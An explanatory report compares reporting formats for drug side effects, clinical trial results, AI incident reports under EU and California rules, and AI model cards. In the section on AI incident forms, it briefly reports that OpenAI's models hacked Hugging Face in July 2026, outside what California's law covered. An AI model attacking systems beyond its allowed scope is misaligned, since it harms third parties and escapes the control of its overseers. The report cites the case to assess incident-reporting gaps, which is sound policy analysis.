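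Generic drug makers also face less legal risk. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court largely shielded them from lawsuits over inadequate warnings, reasoning that they must copy the brand's label. Public Citizen questioned the basis for this protection when the labels do not match. Liability law may therefore encourage brand-name companies to list too many risks and give generic companies little reason to keep their labels current.

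Duke proposed a single central list of each drug's side effects, separate from any manufacturer's label. Labels would refer to the list instead of repeating it, so an update would reach every version at once. In the meantime, he advised doctors and patients to rely on the brand's label even when the patient takes a generic.

More recent evidence comes mostly from Europe, where the equivalent document is the Summary of Product Characteristics. *The Quality and Reliability of Information in the Summaries of Product Characteristics* (Drelich, Religioni et al., 2022) describes an analysis of 31 medicines that found critical differences between the original and generic versions for more than 60% of them. One generic adrenaline product lacked the warning against use in patients with certain heart conditions. Labels for generic promethazine did not rule out its use in children under two, whose breathing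 it can suppress. Omissions like these matter far more than a difference of ten minor side effects, which is a reason not to judge labels by how many side effects they list.

European documents can be overcautious too. Drelich and colleagues discuss a study of 534 summaries, over 90% of which restricted use in pregnancy and breastfeeding, although many had no data to support the restriction. About two thirds stated that there was no clinical experience in pregnancy.

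### Denmark, the United States and electronic labels in Europe

Regulators in different countries also approve different lists of adverse reactions for the same drug. *Discrepancies in listed adverse drug reactions in pharmaceutical product information* (Eriksson, Aagaard and colleagues, 2014) compared Danish and American documents for 40 drugs that the original manufacturer sold in both countries. Of the 4,003 reactions extracted by hand, 47% were consistent, 39% appeared only in the American document, 8% appeared only in the Danish one, and 6% appeared in both with different frequencies.

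Esomeprazole, a heartburn drug, is one of the two mirror-image forms of the molecule in the older drug omeprazole. The Danish documents listed similar numbers of reactions for the two, 54 and 50. The American label for omeprazole listed 55, but the esomeprazole label listed 154. The 100 that did not appear in the Danish documents were all rare or of unknown frequency.

That apparent over-warning was not typical of the whole sample, since about half of the 1,558 reactions found only on American labels were more frequent. The reactions missing from one country's labels or the other's ranged from flushing to pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can be fatal. Some gaps may just reflect timing, since a few American labels were several years older than their Danish counterparts.

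European rules require companies to assign each reaction to one of five frequency bands, from "very common" (at least 1 in 10 patients) to "very rare" (fewer than 1 in 10,000), or mark its frequency as "not known". FDA only advises companies to group reactions by suitable ranges. Many American labels call anything that affects at least 1 in 100 patients "frequent", which covers two European bands. Readers of the European document can therefore see which of two common side effects is more likely, and software can compare the bands across drugs once it has identified the reactions.

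European regulators are now introducing electronic product information based on FHIR, a newer standard from HL7, the organisation behind SPL. The *Electronic Medicinal Product Information (ePI) FHIR Implementation Guide* includes the same code for the adverse reactions section as American labels, 34084-4. HL7 is also developing a FHIR version of SPL, which its *ValueSet splSectionCodes* lists as in trial use. Shared codes would make it easy to put the Danish and American sections side by side, but someone would still have to decide whether "thirst" in one and "polydipsia" in the other are the same reaction, as Eriksson and colleagues did by hand.

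## Clinical trial results in a public registry

American drug labels describe side effects in free text, but companies and universities report the results of many drug trials in a stricter format. Since 2008, they have entered these results as tables in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry run by the US National Library of Medicine. Journals also publish articles about many of these trials, so researchers can compare what the registry tables and the journal article disclose about the same trial.

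### The 2007 law and its four tables

Before the law was passed, a company that had run several trials could publish only the favourable ones. *ClinicalTrials.gov and Related Projects* (Zarin, Williams and colleagues, 2013) gives antidepressants as an example. Articles also sometimes reported outcomes other than those the researchers had planned to measure, as happened with the epilepsy drug Neurontin.

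The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 addressed both problems. The sponsor, usually the company or university responsible for the trial, must register it and its planned outcomes within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. The sponsor must then submit summary results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome, even if no journal publishes them. The law covers drugs, biological products and medical devices. It exempts phase 1 trials, the small early tests of a drug, and at first also exempted products that FDA had not yet approved. Most of the more than 500,000 studies in the registry fall outside the law, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

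Sponsors enter the results in four parts: the flow of participants through the trial, their characteristics at the start, the outcomes, and the adverse events. The form has no section for discussion or conclusions, where a sponsor could argue that its drug was "well tolerated".

Suppose a trial gives 200 people a new drug and 200 a placebo. In the registry's form, the sponsor enters 200 for each group under "STARTED", then 170 for the drug group and 185 for the placebo group under "COMPLETED". The software calculates that 30 people dropped out of the drug group and 15 out of the placebo group. If the sponsor gives reasons, it picks them from a list of nine that includes "Adverse Event" and "Lost to Follow-up", and the counts for each reason must add up to each group's total dropouts.

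Software then flags missing or inconsistent entries, and staff read every submission before posting it. ECHA did not add staff review to its own completeness check until 2016. *The ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database* (Zarin, Tse and colleagues, 2011) describes entries that staff send back, including an average of 263 hours of sleep a day and a "time to disease progression" reported as a number of people. Staff can reject a mean age of "624 years", but they have no independent data to check "62.4 years" against. By September 2010, sponsors had submitted results for 3,284 trials. The registry had posted results for 2,324 of them, and the other 960 submissions were under review or back with their sponsors for correction.

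### The same trials in the registry and in journals

Riveros, Dechartres and colleagues (2013), in *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov*, compared results posted in the registry with those published in journals. In March 2012 they found 1,592 completed randomized drug trials in phases 3 and 4, the later and usually larger phases, with results in the registry. They randomly sampled 600, excluded six that did not qualify, and searched for a journal article on each of the remaining 594. They found no article for 297 of them, or half. Articles on some of these trials may have appeared later, but at the time the registry was the main public source for their results.

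The researchers excluded trials with only one group or more than three, and articles they could not obtain or read. This left 202 trials with both a registry entry and an article. Two reviewers independently extracted the data from each. They rated a part of the report complete if it contained the numbers needed to combine the trial with others in a meta-analysis.

| Part of the report | Complete in the registry | Complete in the article |
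|---|---|---|
| Flow of participants | 64% | 48% |
| Main outcome | 79% | 69% |
| Adverse events | 73% | 45% |
| Serious adverse events | 99% | 63% |

The last row is the most important for safety because serious adverse events include deaths and hospital admissions. Of the 202 articles, 75 did not give the number of these events for each group. The registry lacked this number for three trials.

Prose alone does not explain the gap, since some journals evidently got more complete reporting from their authors than others. For adverse events in general, reporting was complete in 59% of articles in general medical journals but only 38% in specialty journals, while the registry entries for the two sets of trials were about equally complete.

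### What the form left out

Riveros and colleagues also counted individual items, and the articles did far better on some of them. The table shows their counts alongside the form as it stood a few months before their search, as described in NIH's *ClinicalTrials.gov "Basic Results" Data Element Definitions* (2011) and, for adverse events, in Zarin and colleagues (2011). Some sponsors will have used earlier versions of the form.

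| Item | Place in the form | Registry | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious adverse events in each group | Required list | 99% | 63% |
| People assigned to each group | Required number | 99% | 95% |
| Spread of a measured outcome, such as blood pressure | Required number | 96% | 64% |
| People lost to follow-up | Optional, from a list of reasons | 66% | 53% |
| Number of events, for yes-or-no outcomes | Required number, but in a unit the sponsor chose | 55% | 66% |
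| People who received the treatment assigned to them | Optional, under a heading the sponsor wrote | 14% | 40% |
| People assessed for eligibility | None | 1% | 65% |

The number of people assessed for eligibility shows how selective a trial was. Suppose the researchers in the earlier example assessed 2,000 people to find their 400 and turned most of the others away because of kidney disease. A doctor whose patients often have kidney disease would want to know that. The registry lists the criteria for joining a trial, but its results tables start with the 400 who joined. Sponsors could add counts only between "STARTED" and "COMPLETED", and people who were turned away never reached "STARTED". Sponsors could mention them only in an optional 350-character box for events before assignment to groups.

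Journal authors had a different form, the participant flow diagram in CONSORT, a guideline for reporting randomized trials that many journals endorse. The diagram's first item is the number of people assessed for eligibility, as shown by the checklist in *Reporting of participant flow diagrams in published reports of randomized trials* by Hopewell, Hirst and colleagues. NIH called its own table "identical in purpose" to the CONSORT diagram but started it one step later. The law may be the reason, since the passage quoted in the National Library of Medicine's training material mentions people who dropped out and people left out of the analysis, but not people turned away.

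Both reports describe the same trial, so differences between trials cannot explain these gaps. The registry's more complete reporting overall does not prove that tables work better than prose, because registry sponsors also had a legal duty to report, a staff review and no word limit. The differences between the rows are stronger evidence of the form's effect, because the same sponsors, under the same law and reviewers, reported nearly everything the form required but almost nothing it had no place for.

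Some of the omissions matter less than the percentages suggest. Only 2% of registry entries gave the total number of people randomized, compared with 90% of articles, but anyone can add up the groups. Many sponsors gave the percentage of people who had an event instead of the number, but a reader can usually work out one from the other. If an entry leaves out the number of people turned away, though, readers can't calculate it from the other figures.

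A form's reporting threshold can also exclude information. The registry requires all serious adverse events, but other adverse events only if they affect more than 5% of a group. If 9 of the 200 people on the drug had nosebleeds and nobody on the placebo did, the sponsor could leave the nosebleeds out. Almost all registry entries that did not list every adverse event listed only the common ones. But the threshold applies equally to favourable and unfavourable results, whereas 29 articles reported only the events that differed significantly between groups. No registry entry did this.

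The gap at the start of the flow table remains in the October 2019 version of the form, *Results Information Data Elements Definitions*, where the reasons for excluding people before assignment go in a free-text box limited to 350 characters.

### Mismatches and vague entries

Riveros and colleagues checked whether numbers were reported but did not check their accuracy. Comparing the registry with the article is a partial test of accuracy, but they could not compare the main result for 96 of the 202 trials, often because one source lacked a number. In other cases the two sources used different measures, such as patients' final scores in the registry and the change from the start of the trial in the article.

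Both sources reported event counts for yes-or-no outcomes in 31 trials, and the counts matched in 27. Four mismatches are too few to estimate an error rate reliably, and they do not show which source was wrong. A matching count could also be wrong, because both sources can contain the same mistake.

Vague entries make it harder to tell whether a sponsor has changed its plans. Zarin and colleagues (2011) examined the main outcome that sponsors had registered for 100 trials. A full description might specify anxiety, the Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale, the change after eight weeks, and the share of patients whose score fell by at least half. Only 13% of the entries were this specific, and 36% named only the general area, such as anxiety. A sponsor that has registered only "anxiety" can later choose whichever scale makes its drug look best, and the published article will still match the registry.

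Free wording also makes trials harder to compare. *Second thoughts on the final rule* counted 8,161 different names for participants' characteristics at the start of trials, 85% of which appeared only once. Some of this variety is legitimate, because an eye-drop trial and an antidepressant trial need to record different things. But the form required only age and gender and let sponsors name everything else.

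### How many sponsors post results, and when

All the trials in Riveros and colleagues' sample had posted results, so the 99% figure for serious adverse events does not apply to trials without them. According to FDA (2026), 29.6% of the trials that very probably fall under the law and are past their deadline have no results in the registry. If sponsors of the rest are as thorough as those in the 2012 sample, the registry has serious adverse event data for about 70 of every 100 such trials. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out that FDA did not disclose which years it had examined.

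The share of trials that post results on time is less certain. FDA does not publicly track compliance, so the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute does, on a website called *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* In *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, Malički, Nachev and colleagues (2025) cite its April 2025 figure of 20,039 out of 25,691 trials, or 78%. They describe the 20,039 as trials that reported within a year, but the website also has a category for late reports. If the total includes those, the share on time is lower. Other evidence suggests that delays are common. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that results took more than a year to appear on average. Riveros and colleagues had found a median of 19 months,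 although that included the time for staff review.

The legal duty to report results does seem to increase reporting. *Seamless trials in oncology* found results in the registry for 17% of phase 1 cancer trials, which the law exempts, and 55% of trials that combined phases 1 and 2, which it can cover. The two kinds of trial differ in other ways, so the law may explain only part of that gap. Malički and colleagues found registry results for 46% of 1,091 trials with ties to seven California universities. The law applied to only 92 of these trials, and only two of those had overdue results for which a California university was mainly responsible.

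When sponsors do comply, the registry can preserve results that would otherwise be hard to find. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Oncology Trial Results Reporting Over a 10-Year Period*, studied cancer trials that had ended by September 2017. Of the trials that stopped early and reported results, 70% reported them only in the registry. Sponsors may stop a trial because the treatment is failing or causing harm, which other researchers need to know before they try something similar.

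A sponsor can also conceal a missing report by leaving inaccurate information in another field. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites research by Jones and colleagues, who found that some sponsors left finished trials marked as "ongoing" to avoid disclosing results.

FDA can fine sponsors up to $10,000 a day for failing to report trial results, according to Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026). It first sends a warning called a pre-notice, then a formal notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor 30 days to correct the problem. By April 2026, FDA had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. Campaigners had asked for at least 250 pre-notices a year, according to FDA's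 reply to them (2024).

On 30 March 2026, FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. Results for some of these trials had been submitted but may not have passed the staff review. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received noncompliance letters in October. In July, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of formal notices still showed no fines. Some sponsors may have complied after receiving a notice, but FDA has sent so few that most sponsors with overdue results have had little reason to expect one.

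## Reports of drug side effects and of AI incidents

A trial that gives a new drug to 200 people will probably miss a reaction that affects one patient in 10,000, so doctors, pharmacists and patients report suspected side effects after the drug goes on sale. The EU now requires AI developers to report serious incidents involving the most capable models, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states whose new AI laws include incident reporting. The report forms for drugs and AI are similar enough to compare item by item.

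### From a suspicion to a structured report

Suppose a 62-year-old woman takes a new antibiotic for a bladder infection and gets a rash four days later. Her doctor suspects the antibiotic and fills in an online form. The doctor doesn't have to prove that the antibiotic caused the rash, and the rash doesn't have to be serious. The report, with the rash coded as a MedDRA term, goes into EudraVigilance, the European Medicines Agency's database, and can also reach VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database. If the woman had complained to the manufacturer instead, the company would have had to pass on her report.

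According to *Vigi4Eudra-score* (Christ, Dubrall and colleagues, 2026), a voluntary report like this needs at least four items in Europe: an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. These establish that a real person took a known product and had a problem. Choo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data-Driven Identification of Factors That Influence the Quality of Adverse Event Reports* that these items are often not enough to judge whether the product caused the problem. Without dates, for example, nobody can tell whether a rash started before or after the first tablet.

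The form also has room for a narrative, in which the doctor can write that the rash faded after the woman stopped the antibiotic, or that she had changed her washing powder the same week. Separate fields for every such detail would make the form very long, and most would stay blank. A narrative also helps when the form's designers did not anticipate the kind of problem being reported. In *Factors associated with the completeness of information provided in adverse drug reaction*, a study of 233,516 German reports, Dubrall, Christ and colleagues (2025) found that reports of leaking insulin products and broken contraceptive devices had poorly completed fields. They suspect that some of the missing information did not fit the fields and appeared only in the narrative.

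### The vigiGrade completeness score

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which runs VigiBase, scores each side-effect report by how much of the information needed to judge cause its fields contain. *vigiGrade* (Bergvall, Norén and Lindquist, 2013) describes the method. Three of the centre's experts sorted ten items by importance and agreed on a penalty for omitting each one.

| Item | Penalty if missing | Multiply by |
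|---|---|---|
| Time to onset (from starting the drug to the reaction) | 50% | 0.5 |
| Age, sex, indication (what the drug was for), outcome of the reaction | 30% each | 0.7 each |
| Dose, country, reporter's occupation, type of report, free-text comments | 10% each | 0.9 each |

The score starts at 1, and each missing item reduces it:

C = (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − P₁₀)

P is the item's penalty if it is missing and zero if it is present. Suppose the doctor leaves out the woman's age and the date she started the antibiotic, which is needed to calculate the time to onset. The report scores 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Adding only the date would raise the score to 0.7, and adding only the age would raise it to 0.5. A report with none of the ten items scores 0.07.

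Multiplication lets one important gap lower the score sharply. The ten penalties add up to 220%, so subtracting them would give many reports scores below zero, and the centre would have had to make each penalty much smaller to avoid this.

Vague information carries a smaller penalty than missing information. If the doctor writes "adult" instead of an age, the penalty is 10%. Imprecise dates carry a penalty of 10% or 30% if they leave open whether the drug came before the reaction.

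When a report names several suspected drugs or reactions, the software scores each pair of drug and reaction and takes the average. If the woman was also taking a painkiller and the doctor recorded its start date, the pair with the painkiller would score 0.7, because only her age is missing. The report would then score (0.35 + 0.7) / 2, or about 0.53.

Bergvall and colleagues call a report well documented if it scores above 0.8. To score that high, a report must include time to onset and all four of the 30% items, and it can lack at most two of the others. Two gaps give a score of 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9), and a third lowers it to 0.73.

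### How complete the reports are

Of the 3.3 million reports that VigiBase received between January 2007 and January 2012, 13% were well documented. The median completeness score was 0.41. Christ and colleagues adapted the score for EudraVigilance and applied it to about 15,000 reports in four sets. Mean scores ranged from 0.41, for all German reports from the last quarter of 2021, to 0.59, for a sample of reports about children whose reactions had led to or prolonged a hospital stay. Some reports scored only 0.10, even though four items are required in every report.

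The European version penalizes partial dates more heavily because the exported data contain only full dates. If a patient remembers only that they started the drug "in March", the report loses the whole 50%.

More recent figures for VigiBase show little improvement. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) gives a mean of 0.35 for reports from before 2015 and 0.38 for those since, excluding reports on COVID-19 vaccines. Bergvall and colleagues had reported a mean of 0.45 for all reports up to January 2012, so the two studies evidently calculated the mean differently, and only comparisons within each study are reliable.

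A more detailed format did not by itself produce more complete reports. VigiBase accepts an older, simpler format and a newer international standard called E2B, which has fields for nearly everything an assessor could want. From 2007 to 2012, 22% of reports in the older format were well documented, compared with 11% of those in E2B. E2B specifies how to record a patient's age, but it does not ensure that reporters find it out. The format may not explain the difference, because E2B arrived at around the same time as compulsory reporting by drug companies, whose reports tend to be worse.

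*Comparison of the Completeness of Spontaneously Reported Adverse Drug Reactions* (Dedefo, Kassie and colleagues, 2025) measured that difference for three classes of diabetes drug. In Canada, reports sent directly by patients or health professionals contained 82% of the items the researchers looked for, compared with 57% for reports sent through companies. In Britain, the figures were 80% for patients, 82% for professionals and 69% for companies. The companies may have lost some of the information, or the patient or doctor may never have supplied it.

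In Malaysia, 67% of reports in the newer E2B format were well documented, compared with 17% of those in the older format. But Malaysia had also improved its training, staffing and reporting tools. Choo and colleagues found that the number of staff at the national centre was the strongest predictor of a well-documented report among those in the older format. Italy, with a largely paper-based system, had the highest rate of well-documented reports of any country with at least 1,000 reports, at 65%. Its regional centres contact doctors and patients when a report lacks important information.

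Good form design can also improve reports. Worldwide, only 4% of reports from patients and other non-professionals were well documented, but in Denmark more than half were. The Danish authority gives patients an easy-to-use online form that focuses on the key information.

### What the score misses

Like other completeness checks, the score does not measure whether entries are true. It also does not reflect whether they make the drug a more or less likely cause of the reaction. For example, a report of a rash two years after a single tablet gets full marks for time to onset, even though the tablet is unlikely to have caused the rash.

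The score depends on whether a report has a narrative, but not on what the narrative contains. If a doctor writes "62-year-old woman" in the text and leaves the age field blank, the report's score still drops by 30%. Christ and colleagues compared their software's scores with those people had given 94 reports after reading the narratives. The two scores differed by at least 0.3 for 19% of the reports. Only 5% to 7% of reports differed that much between the software and VigiBase, whose scores also ignore the text. The narratives probably explain part of the gap, but the human readers also differed from the software in scoring only the main drug and reaction in each report.

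The score leaves out some strong evidence. If the rash fades after the woman stops taking the antibiotic, that supports a connection, but the score doesn't count this item because it doesn't apply to every case. For example, nobody can stop a vaccine after the injection. The score also leaves out items where a blank could mean either "none" or "not known".

As with safety data sheets, some completed fields in side-effect reports contain no information. Matlala, Lubbe and Steyn (2023), in *The completeness of adverse drug reaction reports in South Africa*, examined 8,438 reports and found the outcome missing on 11% and marked "unknown" on another 63%. A search for blanks would have found only about one in seven of the reports without a usable outcome. Christ and colleagues' version of the score penalises both blank and "unknown" entries.

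Counting "unknown" as a completed entry can distort a trend. The share of VigiBase reports with an entry in the indication field rose from 51% before 2015 to 69% afterwards, according to Panajotovikj and Mestres. But the entry "Product used for unknown indication" also rose, from 11% to 22%. If the reports with that entry gave no other indication, the share with a known indication grew by about 8 percentage points, not 18.

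Despite these gaps, higher scores are associated with reports that experts can use. Dubrall and colleagues studied 479 reports for which assessors had already tried to judge whether the drug caused the side effect. The assessors had found a connection at least possible in 274 and could not reach a judgement in 204. Average scores were higher in the first group for reports from doctors, pharmacists and patients, although the difference was less clear for doctors. This supports reading high-scoring reports first. It is weaker evidence that high scores indicate real side effects, because missing dates can themselves prevent a judgement, and most of the 274 were only "possible". The Uppsala Monitoring Centre ranks possible side effects for investigation using completeness and other inputs, such as how many countries have reported them.

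The score has also exposed faults in how countries send their data. In 2011 the average for American reports fell from 0.45 to 0.30. The centre found that the unit of age had started arriving in the wrong format, so its software treated every patient's age as missing. For example, E2B requires the code 801 for years, and the software rejects the word "years". The centre also noticed that Italian reports lacked outcomes. Italy resent them all with outcomes, which helped it reach its 65%.

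### The AI incident forms

AI incident reporting is much newer, and the main forms are at different stages.

| Form | Content | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OECD common framework | 29 criteria, 7 of them mandatory | A policy paper that countries can adapt |
| EU template for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Nine items | Published in November 2025 |
| EU template for high-risk systems | Five sections | Published as a draft in September 2025 |
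| California's critical safety incident report | Four items | Portal open, first public summary due from 2027 |

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, cut its list of possible criteria for AI incident reports from 88 to 29, partly based on how often they were relevant (OECD). *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* presents the resulting framework as a common starting point that countries can tailor to their own laws. The criteria it calls "mandatory" are therefore those a complete report should contain, and no company has to file a report unless a country adopts the framework.

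The EU has two templates for incident reports because it regulates models and their uses separately. The first is for general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most capable models. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates it to 4 November 2025. The AI Act makes reporting a legal duty, but the details come from a voluntary code of practice that the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance.

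act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists what providers have to report. The first seven items are the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the provider's response, and any recommendations to the authorities. The other two are an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns, such as near misses.

The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. It needs only the first seven items, and the provider must record what it does not yet know. Updates follow every four weeks until the incident is resolved, with a final report up to 60 days later. Reporting in stages addresses a problem that Bergvall and colleagues suspected in drug reporting, where 15-day deadlines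 may have led companies to send reports before they had the facts. But act legal notes that the template has no clear field for whether a report is the first, an update or the final one. Without that field, software cannot determine whether a missing root cause analysis is overdue or not yet due.

The second EU template covers high-risk systems, such as AI used in certain safety-critical products. The European Commission invited comments on a draft until November 2025 and expected the duty to report incidents to apply from August 2026 (*AI Act*, 2025). National Law Review (2026) reports that the EU has since postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, which probably also delays these incident reports.

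California's law requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. According to the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack, the report must include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Amending the report later is optional. Developers and members of the public use the same portal, run by the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*). The office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public.

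Outsiders can't yet judge how complete these reports are, because the reports are exempt from public records requests and the first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. Even the copies that lawmakers receive may have trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025).

California's form also covers a much narrower range of events than the doctor's form. A doctor can report a rash that is only a suspected reaction, but an AI incident has to meet a legal definition. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law did not cover the hack, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Improving the form's four items would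 not have produced a report, because nobody was required to file one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical case studies, considers voluntary channels alongside mandatory thresholds. Voluntary channels could capture incidents that fall outside the legal definition.

### Which fields carry over

The EU template for general-purpose models has counterparts to most of the items in a drug side-effect report. California's law has fewer, though the state's portal may include items that the law doesn't list.

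| Side-effect report | EU template | California's law |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected drug | Model involved | Not listed |
| Reaction, coded in MedDRA | Resulting harm | Plain description |
| Patient | Victim or affected group | Not listed |
| Start of treatment, start of reaction | Start and end of the incident | Date of the incident |
| Dose | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Narrative | Chain of events, root cause | Plain description |

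The product is the easiest field to transfer, provided the developer gives the exact version. The harm field is harder to transfer because AI has no vocabulary of harms as widely shared as MedDRA. A form could list broad types of harm, such as injury, financial loss and security breach, and leave the details to the narrative.

Drug exposure has no ready equivalent in AI incidents. The woman took a known amount of one substance for a known number of days. A person might exchange three messages with a chatbot or confide in it for months, and a software agent might take thousands of steps with nobody watching. No single unit like the milligram covers all of these. The victim may also never have used the model. OpenAI's models affected Hugging Face from outside, so a field for the victim's "dose" would make no sense in that case. It would be more useful to record what the model could do at the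 time, such as whether it had internet access or could run code.

Time to onset, the most important item in the vigiGrade score, applies to only some AI incidents. If someone develops delusions after months of talking to a chatbot, the date of the first conversation matters for much the same reason as the date of the first tablet. But if an AI agent writes a security flaw into a company's software in March and a thief exploits it in September, the incident could be dated to either month, and a single date would not show the delay. A form could have separate fields for when the model acted, when the harm began and when somebody noticed it.

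Neither drug side effect reports nor AI incident reports show how many people used the product or how often they used it, so report counts can't be used to compare risk. For example, if one model has 20 reported incidents in 10 million sessions and another has 5 in 1 million, the first has more incidents but a lower rate, at 2 per million sessions compared with 5. Reports also tend to over-represent serious cases. Panajotovikj and Mestres warn that the share of drug reports that involve a death greatly overstates how often the reported reactions are fatal.

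Drug regulators partly get around this problem by comparing the share of a drug's reports that mention a reaction with the share among reports on other drugs. If 3% of reports on an antibiotic mention a torn tendon and 0.5% of reports on all other drugs do, the ratio is 6, which is a reason to investigate. With a minimum of five reports per pair, this method flags 1.6 million pairs of drugs and reactions in the American database, so a flag is far from proof. The method also depends on codes for both the drug and the reaction and on a very large number of reports, neither of which AI incident reporting has yet.

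AI developers could supply actual usage figures as denominators for incident rates, since their servers record how much people use each model. Neither the EU template's nine items nor California's four include such a figure. A useful count would have to separate short chats from agents that work all day, because the risks per session are very different.

Developers may also be able to investigate a single case better than a doctor can. The doctor relies on the woman's memory and cannot safely give her the antibiotic again to see whether the rash returns. A developer that has kept its logs can read what the model received and produced, and run the same input again. The result may differ, because models generate text partly at random and the files or websites an agent used may have changed. Under the EU template, the root cause analysis should include the inputs and outputs. A member of the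 public who files a report in California will usually have only their own side of the exchange.

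## Model cards and technical formats for describing AI models

An incident report identifies the model involved, but readers have to consult the model card to learn what the model was for or how its developer tested it. Model cards spread without being legally required, so they give some idea of what a voluntary format can achieve.

### From nine headings to a file on Hugging Face

Mitchell and colleagues proposed nine headings: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. They suggested points to cover under each but left the wording to the developer.

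Most cards are now on Hugging Face, where each card is a text file. The file starts with a short header that software can read, with named entries such as the licence, the language, the training datasets and the task the model performs. Below the header, developers write whatever they like under headings they choose. The site's search filters rely on the header, so a visitor can list every translation model with a permissive licence, but not every model whose developer tested it for dangerous advice, because the header has no entry for that.

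### How much developers fill in

The best-known early study of these cards, by Liang, Rajani and colleagues in 2024, covered 32,111 of them. Developers usually described the training but often left blank the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same three gaps. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a separate study of 159,000 models, which found disclosed training datasets for 14%, information on bias for 18% and a specified licence for 32%.

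By 22 December 2025 the site had grown to 2,305,649 models, of which 753,881 (33%) had no card, according to *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026). About 1.5 million lacked the header entry for the model's task, which takes a few seconds to fill in. In 14 cases the file that should have held the card contained the model's numerical parameters instead.

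Many of the cards that do exist are probably templates that nobody completed, like the ones ECHA's staff learned to reject. Bajcsy and Keyrouz also counted the words in all the cards, and the most frequent included "information", "needed", "optional", "mixed" and "precision". The template that Hugging Face supplies marks every unfilled entry "More Information Needed", labels some headings "optional" and gives mixed precision (a way of saving memory during training) as an example. The template is a likelier explanation for the word counts than the one Bajcsy and Keyrouz suggest, which is that developers prefer specific technical details, such as mixed precision, to abstract descriptions.

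Most of these models have hardly any users, so the gaps do less harm than the totals suggest. Bajcsy and Keyrouz sampled evenly across the download ranking, and nearly all the models in their sample had 102 downloads or fewer. Popular models are much better documented. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026 and found that 498 had cards, 376 of which had safety-specific fields. But the study searched for safety keywords, so it may have counted passing mentions, and developers often buried the safety information in general text.

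In *AI Model Cards*, Mehraj, Cao and colleagues read 90 cards for popular models in April 2025. They took 50 from Hugging Face, 20 from the data science site Kaggle, and 10 each from Nvidia's and Google's catalogues.

| Topic | Cards that cover it, out of 90 |
|---|---|
| Basic details of the model | 85 |
| Intended use | 69 |
| Training data | 39 |
| Limitations | 38 |
| Risks, including misuse | 34 |
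| Measures against those risks | 4 |
| Bias | 22 |
| Measures against bias | 5 |

The figure for intended use is inflated, because many of those entries explained how to run the model rather than what it was suitable for. It is more worrying that 34 cards described risks but only 4 described measures against them. A company considering one of these models learns that something could go wrong but not whether the developer did anything about it. The sample is small and includes simple image and speech models, for which a short card may be enough. But even Google, where the model card originated, did not follow its own template consistently. Its seven cards for the Gemini models contained less than its three for the smaller Gemma models.

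It is unclear whether better cards attract more users. Bajcsy and Keyrouz compared cards with a draft standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by counting the words they shared. Across models with a wide range of downloads, the ranking by shared words correlated weakly with the ranking by downloads, at 0.31 in one sample and 0.33 in another. Among the most popular models, there was no correlation. Longer cards naturally share more words with any template, and developers with many users have more reason to write long cards, so the weak correlation doesn't show that documentation attracted the users.

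### The AI Transparency Atlas

In December 2025, Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names across 100 Hugging Face cards and the documents for five leading models. They used software to group names with similar meanings, which gave approximate counts of 97 names for sections on usage, 52 for evaluation, 38 for training and 8 for the licence. None of the 90 cards that Mehraj and colleagues studied used the original heading "Quantitative Analyses". Developers instead put their results under names such as "Performance", "Benchmarks" and "Evaluation results".

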